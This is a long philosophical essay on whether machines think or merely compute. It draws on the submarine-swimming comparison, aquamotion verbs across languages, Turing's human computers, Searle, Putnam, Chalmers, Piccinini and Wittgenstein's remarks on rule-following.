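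They are right that a shipyard can do without the word "swim", but on their own definition it marks a difference that matters to engineers. A robotic fish that flexes its tail needs a very different design from a submarine with a propeller, and most English speakers would say that the robotic fish swims. Engineers can ignore the word because they have more exact ways of describing how things move. AI researchers can ignore "think" as safely only if they have more exact terms for whatever it refers to, and people disagree about what that is.

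Later in the chapter, Russell and Norvig compare artificial minds with artificial urea, which is urea because it has all the right physical properties, and with an artificial Picasso, which is not a Picasso, however good it looks, because Picasso did not paint it. They conclude that convention determines whether properties or origins matter, and that we have no convention yet for artificial minds. But the urea example does not fit this conclusion well. Chemists had argued hotly about whether organic and inorganic chemistry could be united, and a laboratory synthesis, not a convention, showed that they could.

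Russell and Norvig also quote the philosopher John Searle, who pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't leave anyone wet. They reply that most people are comfortable saying that a simulation of addition is addition. They write that whether mental processes are more like storms or addition depends on your theory of mental states. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the question is ill-defined, since a theory of mental states can presumably be true or false.

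The popular version of the comparison is also about engineering. Smithsonian magazine's *The Turing Test Measures Something, But It's Not "Intelligence"* credits Chomsky with the observation that we don't require a machine that moves underwater to swim, and that a submarine is "no less of an achievement" for being unable to do the backstroke. The science journalist Dan Falk wrote the article in 2014, just after a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had fooled 33% of the judges at an event in London. His point was that a useful machine need not imitate a person. Few people would disagree, but Falk takes for granted that submarines can't swim, and Chomsky denies that there is any such fact. Someone convinced that no machine will ever think could therefore agree with Falk and still reject Chomsky's argument in *New Horizons*.

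### How languages divide motion in water

Lander, Maisak and Rakhilina (2008), in *Domains of aqua-motion*, compared such verbs in 43 languages and found three broad kinds of motion in water. Swimming is the self-propelled motion of a person or animal. Sailing is the motion of vessels and the people aboard them. Floating is the uncontrolled motion of something like a log in a current or a carrot in soup.

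English has separate basic verbs for swimming, sailing and floating. Russian has two related verbs, *plyt'* and *plavat'*, which differ roughly in whether the motion has a direction, and either can describe a sportsman, a boat or a log. The German verb *schwimmen* can also describe all three, although German has more specialised verbs too. In *Lexical Conflation Patterns in Dutch Aquamotion Verbs*, Divjak and Lemmens find that the choice of verb in Dutch depends on whether the swimmer's own body, a vessel or the water drives the motion.

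| Language | A person or a fish | A ship under way | A log in the current |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | swim | sail | float, drift |
| Russian | *plyt'*, *plavat'* | *plyt'*, *plavat'* | *plyt'*, *plavat'* |
| German | *schwimmen* | *schwimmen*, *segeln* | *schwimmen*, *treiben* |
| Dutch | *zwemmen* | *varen* | *drijven* |

In Dutch, Dijkstra's first language, the answer to his question is clearly no. Divjak and Lemmens looked at 234 sentences with *zwemmen* ("to swim") from newspapers, magazines and books. In 223 of them the verb had its literal sense, and the swimmers were nearly all people or animals. The closest to exceptions were some spermatozoa and some unidentified "little things" in polluted water. Saying that a boat *zwemt* to the other side would suggest that it was moving like a human being.

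In Russian, the same verb can describe a submarine and a swimmer. Indonesian partly allows this. Its ordinary verb for swimming normally applies only to living things. *Menyelam*, which means to dive or to swim under water, follows the same rule, with submarines as the only exception. English speakers also say that submarines dive.

Usage also changes over time and has odd gaps. The two Russian verbs seem to have meant almost only floating in Old Russian, and speakers later extended them to swimmers and ships. Persian speakers say that a single fish "swims" but that a school of fish "goes". Finnish and Hungarian each have a verb that covers both swimming and floating, according to CLICS, a database of words that express more than one concept.

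This variation supports part of Chomsky's argument. An English speaker who denies that submarines swim and a Russian speaker who uses *plavat'* for them do not disagree about anything, and inspecting the submarine would not show which language is right. But the variation need not be arbitrary. Koptjevskaja, Rakhilina and Divjak, in *Aquamotion Verbs in Slavic and Germanic*, find that English, Dutch and Swedish verbs all distinguish active from passive motion, though they draw the boundaries differently. Lander and colleagues argue that their three-way division has an objective basis because it recurs in unrelated languages. Even a language with one general verb often has additional verbs for a single kind of motion, such as German *treiben* for drifting.

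Their evidence is limited, because they took whichever languages they could get good information on, and 19 of the 43 are Indo-European. They also admit that the exact nature of the distinction is unclear. *Verbs of aquamotion*, another version of the paper, counts drifting separately and so has four kinds. But some real difference is clear without a typology, since a Russian speaker who uses one verb for the swimmer and the log can still tell that only the swimmer is trying to reach the bank.

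All of this evidence is about verbs for motion in water, and a study of verbs for thinking might come out differently. But suppose it came out the same way, and some language had one everyday verb for what a mathematician and a pocket calculator do. Its speakers could truthfully say that both do it. They would still know no more than English speakers about whether the calculator understands numbers, just as nobody can tell from *plyt'* whether the thing in the water is alive. Variation between languages can show that a choice of verb doesn't settle the question about machines, but not that there is no question.

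### What remains when the words are gone

Chalmers's elimination test makes the difference between the two cases easier to see. If two people who disagree about whether a submarine swims stop using "swim" and its synonyms, they will still agree that a motor turns the propeller, the propeller pushes the hull through the water and the crew steers. Nintil's *All aboard the Turing Submarine*, a short blog post, imagines them then arguing about whether a propeller is a bodily appendage, but if they stop using "bodily appendage" too, they have nothing left to argue about.

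Nintil objects that thinking is different, because someone may deny that a machine thinks even if it can do everything a person can, on the grounds that it parrots answers without knowing what it is doing. If thinking involves consciousness or understanding, Nintil argues, the dispute is no longer semantic, because a system either lacks consciousness or has it to some degree. Nintil accepts that engineers may not need to care about this, unless a machine would have to be conscious to do a certain job. That exception bears on both Dijkstra and the textbook.

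The objection works only if the speaker counts consciousness or understanding as part of thinking. Someone who uses "thinks" to mean only "works something out" can agree that the machine thinks and still doubt that it is conscious. If the other person also doubts that it is conscious, the two may disagree only about the word "thinks".

A defender of the comparison can also reply that "consciousness" and "understanding" need the same treatment as "thinking". Russell and Norvig read Turing as making this reply, since he held that the question of machine consciousness is just as ill-defined as the question of whether machines can think. A noun does not always name a single property. For example, biologists agree that viruses carry genes, evolve and cannot reproduce outside a host cell, and it is hard to see what asking whether viruses are "alive" could then settle except which label to use.

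This treatment works fairly well for "understanding", and it turns up real questions. Without the word, people can still ask whether the machine can handle a problem in unfamiliar wording, notice when a question rests on a false assumption, or use its answer in a new case. They may well disagree, but they can find out who is right. The submarine case raised no such questions, so Nintil's objection succeeds to that extent. Some people would say that a machine could do all of this and still understand nothing, usually meaning that its words are not about anything or that it has no experiences.

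"Conscious" is a harder case, since a dispute over it may be one of Chalmers's bedrock disputes, which the elimination test can't tell from verbal ones. Nintil assumes that people who argue over whether a machine is conscious disagree about the machine. The comparison with submarines can't show that they disagree only about the word, because nobody supposes that a submarine's swimming has an inner side that an observer could miss.

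## Whether computing is a fact about a machine

Many people who deny that machines think readily agree that they compute, which seems safer to say because it makes no claim about consciousness or understanding. But on one reading, the person computes and the machine is only an instrument, like a pen. Searle has argued for something close to this. In his view, nothing in the physics of a machine makes it a computer, and it computes only because people treat its states as symbols. If he is right, someone who says that a machine "merely computes" is partly describing how people treat it.

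### When computers were people

Until about the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was usually a person who calculated for a living. Computers produced astronomical and logarithmic tables and, in wartime, artillery firing tables. Greif (2020), in *Invention, Intension and the Limits of Computation*, describes their work as collective but centrally directed. Someone with mathematical training broke a complex calculation down into elementary arithmetic, and the computers needed only modest skill to carry out the steps.

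A table of squares shows how this could work. The squares begin 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and the gaps between them are 1, 3, 5, 7, 9. Each gap is 2 more than the one before, so a computer can extend the table just by adding. The next gap is 9 + 2 = 11, so the next square is 25 + 11 = 36. Someone who has never heard of squaring can produce a correct table this way. For logarithms, the planner had to work out new starting values and gaps for each short stretch of the table, but the computers still only added and subtracted.

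Turing wanted to prove that no general method can determine, for every formula in a standard system of logic, whether it is provable. He therefore needed an exact account of what following a method involves, and he got it by analysing a person working with pencil and paper. Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, calls this person "the computer" and simplifies the job as follows.

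- The computer writes symbols in squares, as in a child's arithmetic book. A single row of squares, or tape, is enough.
- There are finitely many symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart.
- The computer can take in only so many squares at a glance. (Few readers can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.)
- The computer has finitely many "states of mind", for much the same reason that there are finitely many symbols.
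- In each simple step, the computer changes one symbol or looks at a nearby square, and may also change to another state of mind. The current state of mind and the symbols in view determine the step.

Turing then says we can "construct a machine to do the work of this computer". The machine has one internal state for each of the person's states of mind, and it scans the squares the person would look at.

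Turing shows how to describe computing without the psychological-sounding term "state of mind." He imagines a computer, here a person, who does one step at a sitting, then goes away and forgets it. To resume later, the person has to leave a note explaining how to do the next step and how to write the next note. The note replaces the state of mind, so everything that affects the result is on paper, and the person's other thoughts and feelings don't change the digits.

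By 1950 Turing had to specify which kind of computer he meant. He explained digital computers as machines intended to do anything a "human computer" could do, meaning someone who follows fixed rules and has no authority to depart from them. "Computer" alone later came to mean the machine, as "dishwasher" did. The change looks like a decision of the kind Chomsky describes, because nobody had to discover that the machines were computers. But people had a good reason for it, since the machine did the same job as the person and, on Turing's analysis, could do it by corresponding steps.

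### A machine that computes one third

One of the machines in Turing's 1936 paper has four states, here called W, X, Y and Z. It starts in state W on a blank tape and follows this table.

| State | Square scanned | What the machine does | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | blank | prints 0, moves one square right | X |
| X | blank | moves one square right | Y |
| Y | blank | prints 1, moves one square right | Z |
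| Z | blank | moves one square right | W |

In state W, the machine prints 0, moves right and goes into state X. In state X, it skips a square and goes into state Y, where it prints 1, moves right and goes into state Z. It then skips another square and returns to state W. (Turing liked to leave every other square free for rough notes, although this machine makes none.) If we ignore the gaps, the tape reads 010101 and so on for ever. Turing puts a point in front of the digits and reads them as a binary fraction, 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, which adds up to one third.

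In the technical sense, computing means following a finite table of rules. The table determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next, based on its current state and the symbol it is scanning. A number is computable if such a machine can write out its digits. Pi is computable, but Turing defined a number that no such machine can produce.

The definition lacks a rule for reading the tape. Turing chose binary, but the same digits stand for 1/8 in base three and 1/99 in decimal. The definition also lacks a criterion for when a physical object counts as a machine of this kind. A Turing machine is a mathematical object, and nobody can find one by looking inside a laptop, which contains no tape or printed zeros. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls this second gap the problem of computational implementation, and philosophers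 have argued about it since the 1980s.

### Searle's two arguments

Searle's best-known argument takes for granted that machines handle symbols. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines that he is locked in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese characters by their shapes. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes and passes back the characters the rules prescribe. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

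In *Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (1990), Searle argues that a machine could not think "just by virtue of implementing a computer program", not that machines cannot think at all. Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of the system in the Chinese room, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Chalmers argues that the marks on paper affect one another in a pattern quite distinct from the one in Searle's brain, so we should expect a second mind in the room. This follows only if the right pattern of causes is enough for a mind, which Searle denies. The reply therefore shows that Searle's argument is not decisive, but it does not show that anything in the room understands Chinese.

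Ten years later, Searle decided that he had conceded too much. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he says the room showed that meaning is not intrinsic to symbols, and adds that symbols are not intrinsic to physics. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel, but not of pigeons, because it has to produce a certain physical effect. A computer, by contrast, is a computer because its states count as 0s and 1s, and philosophers had proposed building computers out of water pipes, pigeons, or cats, mice and cheese. If anything that we can label with 0s and 1s will do, Searle argues, then everything is a computer. On this view, the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

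Bozşahin (2018) objects in *Computers Aren't Syntax All the Way Down* that a Turing machine does not consist of symbols alone, because its definition includes basic operations such as reading, writing and moving. In a real computer, something physical has to carry out these operations. This counts against Searle's claim that the physics is irrelevant, but a defender of Searle's wall example can reply that some of the wall's molecular movements may also be labelled "writing".

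### How to make a rock alternate

To see how the labelling works, suppose a rock lying in the morning sun warms from 10 °C to 11, then 12, then 13. Now take a machine that has only two states, A and B, and always switches from one to the other. If it starts in A, it goes through A, B, A, B.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the rock | 10 °C | 11 °C | 12 °C | 13 °C |
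| State of the machine | A | B | A | B |

Let "A" mean "at 10 or 12 degrees" and "B" mean "at 11 or 13 degrees". The rock now goes through A, B, A, B, just as the machine does.

The trick does not depend on anything special about rocks or this machine. We write the sequence we want under the temperatures and label each temperature with the letter below it. If we had wanted A, A, B, B, we would have labelled 10 and 11 as A and 12 and 13 as B. Each of the four temperatures can have either label, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to label them, one for each possible sequence of four As and Bs. The trick can fail only if a temperature repeats. If a cloud had cooled the rock back to 10 degrees at the fourth step, 10 would have to count as both A and B.

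The philosopher Hilary Putnam closed this gap with a proof published in 1988. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets it out in detail. Putnam uses the rock's total physical state, down to the last particle, instead of its temperature. He argues that radiation and gravity from the surroundings keep changing an ordinary object, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. He divides the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages and labels them A, B, A, B, A, B, A. A longer run only needs more stages. One run of WordStar is a very long sequence of states, and a wall goes through enough different states to match it.

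If every object performs every computation, we learn nothing about the brain from being told that it computes, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain the mind as a kind of computation. There would also be no reason to pay more for a faster computer, since a rock would already perform the same computations.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that Putnam's labels fit only what actually happened. A real machine will go into state B whenever it is in state A. The rock went from 10 degrees to 11 because the sun was out, but in the evening it would have gone from 10 to 9. The machine's rules also cover cases that never come up. Someone could match a rock's changes over a morning to a pocket calculator multiplying 25 by 20, but if the user had entered 30 by 20, the calculator would have displayed 600, and nothing about the rock corresponds to that.

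Chalmers shows that this does not settle the matter. If the object contains a clock, we can label its ticks A, B, A, B, and A will lead to B whatever the conditions. If it also has a dial, meaning any part that stays wherever someone sets it, the dial's spare positions can stand for the states that did not come up. Chalmers proves that any object with a clock and a dial implements every machine that has finitely many states and takes no input. He is not much troubled by this, because a machine without input can never respond to anything and is a poor model of a mind.

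It is harder for a system to count wrongly as implementing a machine that takes input, but it can still happen. Chalmers compares two machines that print 0 whatever number they receive. One does nothing else, while the other first works out laboriously whether the number is prime. If the first machine also had a dial and kept a record of all its inputs, it would count as implementing the second, although it never tests whether a number is prime.

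To rule this out, Chalmers requires the machine to have separate parts. Take a two-digit binary counter that goes through 00, 01, 10 and 11 and then starts again. The right digit flips at every step, and the left digit flips only if the right one is 1. We can label the rock's four temperatures with these four pairs, but then we read both digits off a single temperature. Chalmers requires a different region of the object for each digit, and the regions must affect one another correctly in every combination. If someone flips the left switch of a real counter at 01, it shows 11, and at the next step it goes to 00. No one can make the same change to the rock, because it has no separate part for the left digit. A program like WordStar needs a great many such parts, and a wall almost certainly doesn't have them.

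Chalmers himself discusses some of the problems with this reply. An object could still meet his definition without really computing if each of its parts kept a record of all the parts at every step. With three parts, it would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times bigger after 100 steps, so no such object could exist for long. Chalmers still thinks a good definition should exclude it, and he admits that his does not. His requirement of separate regions may also be too strict, since ordinary computers move the same piece of data around in memory.

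A more general drawback is that everything still computes something. A rock implements a machine with only one state, which never does anything, and probably some slightly more complex ones. Chalmers accepts this, because very few objects implement any particular complex machine. In *Does Computation Require Representation?*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini says instead that rocks do not compute at all, or at least not in the sense that computers do.

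### One gate, two functions

Even a machine that meets Chalmers's conditions can have more than one description. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses the example of a logic gate, one of the small circuits that make up a computer. Suppose its output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high.

| First input | Second input | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
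| high | low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

If high voltage stands for 1, the gate computes AND, since the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high voltage stands for 0, the same gate computes OR, since the output is 1 when at least one input is 1. The gate is better evidence for Searle than the wall, because the labels are simple and hold for every possible input.

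*From Maps to Metabolism* concludes that what a system computes always depends on an observer's mapping. The mapping does determine whether this gate computes AND or OR, but no labelling of the wires will make it a gate that outputs 1 exactly when its inputs differ. Such a gate would produce one output voltage for two of the four input combinations and the other voltage for the remaining two, whereas this gate always splits them three to one, whatever we call the voltages. That split is a fact about the gate that all the permitted descriptions share.

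### Piccinini's reply

On Piccinini's mechanistic account, a mechanism is a set of organised parts with functions to perform, as the heart has the function of pumping blood. A mechanism computes if its function is to process states according to a rule that depends only on differences between those states, not on what they are made of. A rock is not a mechanism in this sense. A stomach is one, but it does not compute, because its function is to break down food, which depends on chemistry. A pocket calculator computes, and so would a calculator made of cogs.

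The account also explains how a machine can make a mistake. If a faulty calculator displays 501 for 25 times 20, most people would say that it got the answer wrong. But on a purely causal account like Chalmers's, it has correctly computed a different function that gives 501 for those inputs. Piccinini can say that it failed to do what it was for. He denies that everything computes, but he does not require a computing system's states to represent anything, so he treats what a machine computes as a separate question from what its states mean.

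The drawback of this account is that everything now depends on functions. A calculator is for calculating because people designed it and use it for that, so computing again depends on people, as it did for Searle. It is also hard to say what we should call a calculating machine that came about by accident, a case Wittgenstein raised. Piccinini can reply that we aren't free to interpret a tool's function however we like, since nobody can make a corkscrew into a thermometer by describing it as one. That seems right, but it means that whether a calculator computes depends on its history or users as well as on the machine itself, and examining the circuits alone would not always settle the question.

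The philosopher Oron Shagrir says that many philosophers have settled on the mechanistic account, but he defends a rival view. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, he argues that meaning is part of what makes something a computing system. Laptops and nervous systems compute, in his view, partly because their states represent things, while the states of stomachs, hurricanes and rocks do not. This fits everyday talk about computers fairly well, but the mathematical theory that began with Turing's paper does not seem to need representation. The machine that prints 010101 follows its table whether or not anyone takes the digits to stand for one third.

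### Where the debate stands

Piccinini has since moved towards mappings himself. In a 2024 book with the engineer Neal Anderson, he proposes that we should learn exactly as much about the next steps of a computation from a physical state as from its label. The rock fails this test because we can tell from its temperature of 12 degrees whether the machine is at step 1 or step 3, which we can't tell from the label A alone. A good computer chip does much better because its circuits respond the same way to slightly different high voltages and push them back towards a standard level, so we learn no more about the computation from the exact voltage than from the label "high".

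The new account leaves out what a system is for. This surprised the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski, who comments on the book in *Mapping robustly mechanisms out*. Anderson and Piccinini reply that their conditions can be part of a mechanistic account. They also say that a system too large for anyone to use could still compute, which contradicts Searle's view that computing requires a user or an interpreter.

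Researchers can now test some claims about what a machine computes by experiment. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit with four inputs. One gate outputs 1 if the first two inputs match, another does the same for the last two, and a third outputs 1 if the first two gates agree. The paper also describes a small neural network that has no gates and does the same job by multiplying and adding. Two of its units have equal values exactly when the first two inputs match, so the pair can stand for the first gate. An experimenter can set these two units to the values they would have had for a different input and check whether the output changes as the circuit predicts. The result doesn't depend on who is watching, but it does depend on which translations between network and circuit we allow. The paper treats the choice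 of translations as a serious question, since we can divide the same system into different sets of variables.

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defends Searle's side in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), where he argues that symbolic computation is a "mapmaker-dependent description". He was not speaking for his employer, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). Physical quantities vary continuously, and Lerchner thinks it takes a conscious agent to sort them into a finite set of meaningful states. He may be right that the states need a conscious agent to be meaningful, but the sorting itself does not seem to need one. A chip that pushes every voltage towards high or low would keep doing so if everyone forgot what the voltages stood for.

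Part of this disagreement is about the word "compute". Using Chalmers's subscripts, a machine computes₁ if its parts have the right causal organisation, and it computes₂ if someone also treats its states as symbols. Searle concedes that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, and that we could discover a pattern in his brain matching a computer program. He denies only that such a pattern would itself be a computation, just as a chair-shaped rock is not functioning as a chair until someone sits on it. Chalmers agrees that we can choose among several true descriptions of a machine. So both could say that a forgotten laptop still running in an empty house computes₁ but does not compute₂. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), which defends the view that the right internal organisation can make a system conscious, comes close to admitting this. It grants that symbols assigned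 from outside depend on an observer, and that some readers may prefer to keep the word "computation" for those.

But Searle and Chalmers would still disagree if they gave up the word "compute". Searle holds that a program has no effects beyond those of the physical parts, and that when we explain a computer's behaviour by its program, we are referring to the programmer's intentions. This view is hard to reconcile with bugs. If a program prints every page number twice, the fault is in the program, and it will usually still be there on a new laptop with different chips, although nobody intended it. Chalmers thinks it plausible, though not obvious, that minds arise from causal organisation, and agreeing on how to use "compute" would not settle whether they do.

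### What "merely" adds

The fact that a machine computes doesn't show that it isn't thinking. A human computer who spent the day extending tables computed in Turing's sense, and she was also thinking. People often say that a machine doesn't think because it "merely computes," but to support this they have to show that the machine lacks something she had.

Searle believes he can show this because the woman consciously followed the rules, while the machine, in his view, literally follows none. But that is a claim about consciousness, and he would need to defend it even if nobody had ever called the machine a computer. He also can't consistently say that the machine by its own nature only shuffles symbols, since on his later view it has no symbols of its own.

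People who accept one of the other accounts mean something different by the same sentence. On Piccinini's account, a machine can compute whether or not its states mean anything, so denying that they do is a further claim. On Shagrir's account, a computing machine has states that represent things, so it is contradictory to say that it merely computes because its symbols are about nothing. If Chalmers is right that some computations are enough for a mind, some machines could both compute and think.

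A pocket calculator very probably only computes. The evidence for this is that it can do little besides arithmetic, and we would not have that evidence for a machine that could also discuss the answer.

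## A calculating machine that came about by accident

In notes from the 1940s, the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein asks whether a calculating machine calculates. He imagines one that came into existence by chance and that nobody uses. Someone presses its keys by accident, or an animal walks over them, and it gives the product of 25 and 20. The notes were published after his death as *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* (1956).

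This machine could have exactly the same insides as a shop calculator. If it did not calculate, calculating would take more than a mechanism that gives right answers, and the difference would have to lie in the machine's history or surroundings. This is a strong case for the real-difference view because, unlike Searle's argument about following rules, it does not rest on consciousness.

Wittgenstein does not answer his question with a yes or a no. In the English translation he writes that the machine "calculates" the product, so he can hardly be trying to ban the word. His next remark, which Lupacchini (2026) discusses in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games*, is that "it is essential to mathematics that its signs are also employed in mufti". Mufti is the civilian clothing soldiers wear off duty, and here it stands for the use of signs outside mathematics. The numerals in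 "25 × 20 = 500" have such a use when 25 people each pay 20 euros and the treasurer expects to find 500 in the tin. Wittgenstein thinks that without such uses we would have a game with signs but no mathematics.

### Following a rule

Wittgenstein's remarks about rules in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) supply a full argument, which the notes lack. The argument starts from the claim that calculating is following a rule. Someone who guesses that 25 times 20 is 500 gets the right answer without calculating it.

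Someone can also write down what a rule requires without following the rule. A pupil who copies 500 from a neighbour's page has written the correct product but has not followed the rule of multiplication. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models, says that machines, too, can produce sequences that match the patterns of arithmetic without following the rule of addition.

Wittgenstein's best-known example suggests that having a rule in mind is not enough to distinguish a person who follows it from a copyist. A pupil learns to keep adding 2 and gets everything right up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he went on in the same way. The teacher can give him a second rule for applying the first, but he may misapply that one too. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) explains that any interpretation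 of a rule is itself open to different interpretations, so interpretation alone cannot settle what counts as following the rule. Wittgenstein looks instead to training, custom and agreement. People learn to multiply from others who correct them, and in time they correct themselves and one another.

On this account, the woman who multiplied 25 by 20 followed a rule because of what she can do besides writing 500. If she had written 501, she could have found the mistake and withdrawn the answer. She can justify her answer by saying that she doubled 25 and added a zero, and can explain the method to a child. The accidental machine can do none of this. It could not have made a mistake, as a faulty shop calculator can, because nobody made it for a purpose.

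The remark about mufti and the argument about rules ask for different things, as a few cases show.

| Case | Gives 500 | Numerals have a use outside arithmetic | Can correct and justify the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | yes | yes | yes |
| The pupil who copies | yes | yes | no |
| A shop calculator | yes | yes, for the people using it | no |
| The accidental machine | yes | no | no |

People mostly argue about machines like the shop calculator. Its numerals stand for prices, so Wittgenstein's remark that mathematical signs must also be used "in mufti", outside mathematics, gives no reason to deny that it calculates. The only reason to deny it is the demand for correction and justification, and it is not obvious how much justification we should demand. A human computer who extended a table of squares by adding, and could check her additions, was calculating even if she had no idea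 why the method gave squares.

In another of Wittgenstein's examples, a god creates an exact copy of part of England in the middle of a wilderness, and it lasts for two minutes. One man in it does just what an English mathematician does in the middle of a calculation. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) treats it as obvious that, for Wittgenstein, the man does not calculate, because he has no place in the practice of mathematics. But Wittgenstein only asks whether we ought to say that the man calculates, and adds that we could imagine a past and a future for those two minutes that would make us describe them quite differently. For example, he might be an actor writing out figures he had learned by heart.

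I suspect many readers will say that the two-minute man is calculating, since he could explain his work if somebody asked him in time.

If they are right, the ability is enough, and a machine with the same ability would not need a history either. The paper on AlphaGo itself assumes that, for practical purposes, an AI system can know rules.

### The number 3 and Turing's machines

Wittgenstein had been blunter in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students at Cambridge in 1933–34. He says there that "A machine thinks" seems "somehow nonsensical", as if we had asked whether the number 3 has a colour. He contrasts "Can a machine think?" with a question someone could have asked a hundred years earlier, whether a machine could liquefy a gas, when the only trouble was that no one had yet found a machine that could do it.

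If the comparison holds, no invention could make the sentence true. *Robots* (Putnam, 1964) answers a similar claim, that the meanings of the words rule out a living mechanism. Putnam argues that if they did, nobody could even imagine a robot that thinks or falls in love, any more than a married bachelor, and plainly we can. This is less decisive than it looks, because a children's cartoon can show the number 3 as a yellow character with legs, and it still makes no sense to ask what colour the number is. Putnam also says later in the paper that we can understand a sentence that is neither true nor false, such as "the present King of France is bald". But the *Blue Book* remark mostly reports how the sentence strikes Wittgenstein, so the claim that no invention could make it true has to rest on the argument about rules.

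About a decade after Turing's 1936 paper, Wittgenstein wrote of Turing's machines, "These machines are humans who calculate." This is a fair description of the paper. Lupacchini quotes Turing's friend Gandy, who stressed that Turing was analysing calculation by people and did not refer to calculating machines at all. If the machine's table is a simplified description of a person following rules, it cannot by itself show that following rules is purely mechanical.

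Wittgenstein adds that Turing's point could be put in terms of games, and describes one that breaks down. Each card in a numbered list gives a rule for writing a row of digits. The rule on one card is to take the first digit from card 1's row, the second from card 2's row, and so on. If this card is itself number 10, its rule for the tenth digit is to write whatever that same rule requires. A person can see that this is not an instruction. A machine built on the same plan might loop, with each state causing the next as usual, and only someone who reads its table as a set of instructions could call one of them nonsensical.

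### Ryle, Shanker, and Bennett and Hacker

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1950s that no single activity is common to everything we call thinking. Farming is similar. One farmer ploughs while another milks cows, and neither job is what farming consists of. So nobody can find out whether a machine thinks by looking for a single process that defines thinking. Taken alone, this point might support the claim that machines think, because calculating could be one of the many activities that count as thinking, as Hauser holds.

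But Ryle also thought that the same movement can be two different acts. In a 1968 lecture, he compares two boys who each quickly close one eye. One has a twitch and the other is winking at a friend. A film might show no difference, but only the winker is trying to signal something, and only he can do it clumsily. A defender of the real-difference view can say that the accidental machine's 500 is like the twitch. Ryle, however, explained knowing as a readiness to say and do the right things in many situations. Putnam, who rejects this account, points out that it implies a robot could know anything a person can.

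Stuart Shanker applied Wittgenstein's argument to Turing, most fully in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on the Foundations of AI* (1998). Turing had divided calculation into steps so simple that they seem to need no intelligence. Shanker objects that following a very simple rule is still following a rule. Someone who adds a long column "mechanically" pays little attention, but she can stop and say why she carried a 1. In his view, a mechanism that goes through the matching states follows no rule, however simple.

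Shanker had also claimed that Turing took his 1936 work to entail that the mind is mechanical. Proudfoot and Copeland, in *Turing, Wittgenstein and the Science of the Mind*, reply that the work does not entail this and that there is no reason to think Turing was confused about it. Turing had proved that no machine of his kind can produce certain sequences of digits, so whether a brain can do more than such a machine is a question for science. If they are right, Shanker misjudged Turing, but this does not affect Shanker's point about simple rules.

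The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker are best known for objecting, in a 2003 book, to scientists who say that the brain thinks, believes or decides. They say this attributes to a part of a person what belongs only to the whole person. Like Chomsky's point about brains, the objection does not apply to a pocket calculator, so Bennett and Hacker need a separate argument for machines. The blog post *do computers compute? do calculators calculate?* quotes them as saying that a computer only goes through the processes needed to produce the results of a calculation "without any calculation".

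The post also quotes an objection from the psychiatrist Awais Aftab, who thinks that the machine physically embodies a mathematical relationship, whatever place it has in people's lives. The post replies with the example of an adding machine in a dark room. If a cat steps on the keys for 1 + 2 and a 3 appears, we can say that the machine calculated or that it didn't. But if the machine does a sum of its own, apart from our use of it, how do we know which sum it is? Perhaps each numeral stands for twice its usual value, and the machine has really added 2 and 4 to make 6.

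This works for addition, because doubling every number in a correct sum gives another correct sum, but it fails for Wittgenstein's machine. If 25, 20 and 500 stand for 50, 40 and 1,000, the machine's product is wrong, since 50 times 40 is 2,000. To keep the new reading, we would also have to take the multiplication key to mean "multiply and halve". We are free to do that, so Aftab can't say that the machine multiplies and does nothing else. But all these readings share a pattern that does not depend on us, as with the logic gate that computes AND or OR.

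If Aftab, Bennett and Hacker stopped using the word "calculate", they might mostly agree about the machine itself. All of them could accept that it has the pattern and that it can't justify its answers. They could still disagree about whether finding such a pattern in a brain would help explain how people calculate, and the post discusses the machine mainly because of that question.

### Putnam's robots

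A defender of the decision view will say that the meanings of "calculate" and "think" can broaden to include machines, as the meanings of other words have broadened. Putnam gives the most careful argument for treating such questions as matters of decision, although he applies it to consciousness and to robots far more capable than a calculator. His robots obey the same psychological laws as people but have different parts. One of them, Oscar, is in the state that plays the same role for it as seeing red does for us. Putnam asks whether Oscar is really seeing, thinking or feeling anything, and finds that the usual arguments on both sides fail.

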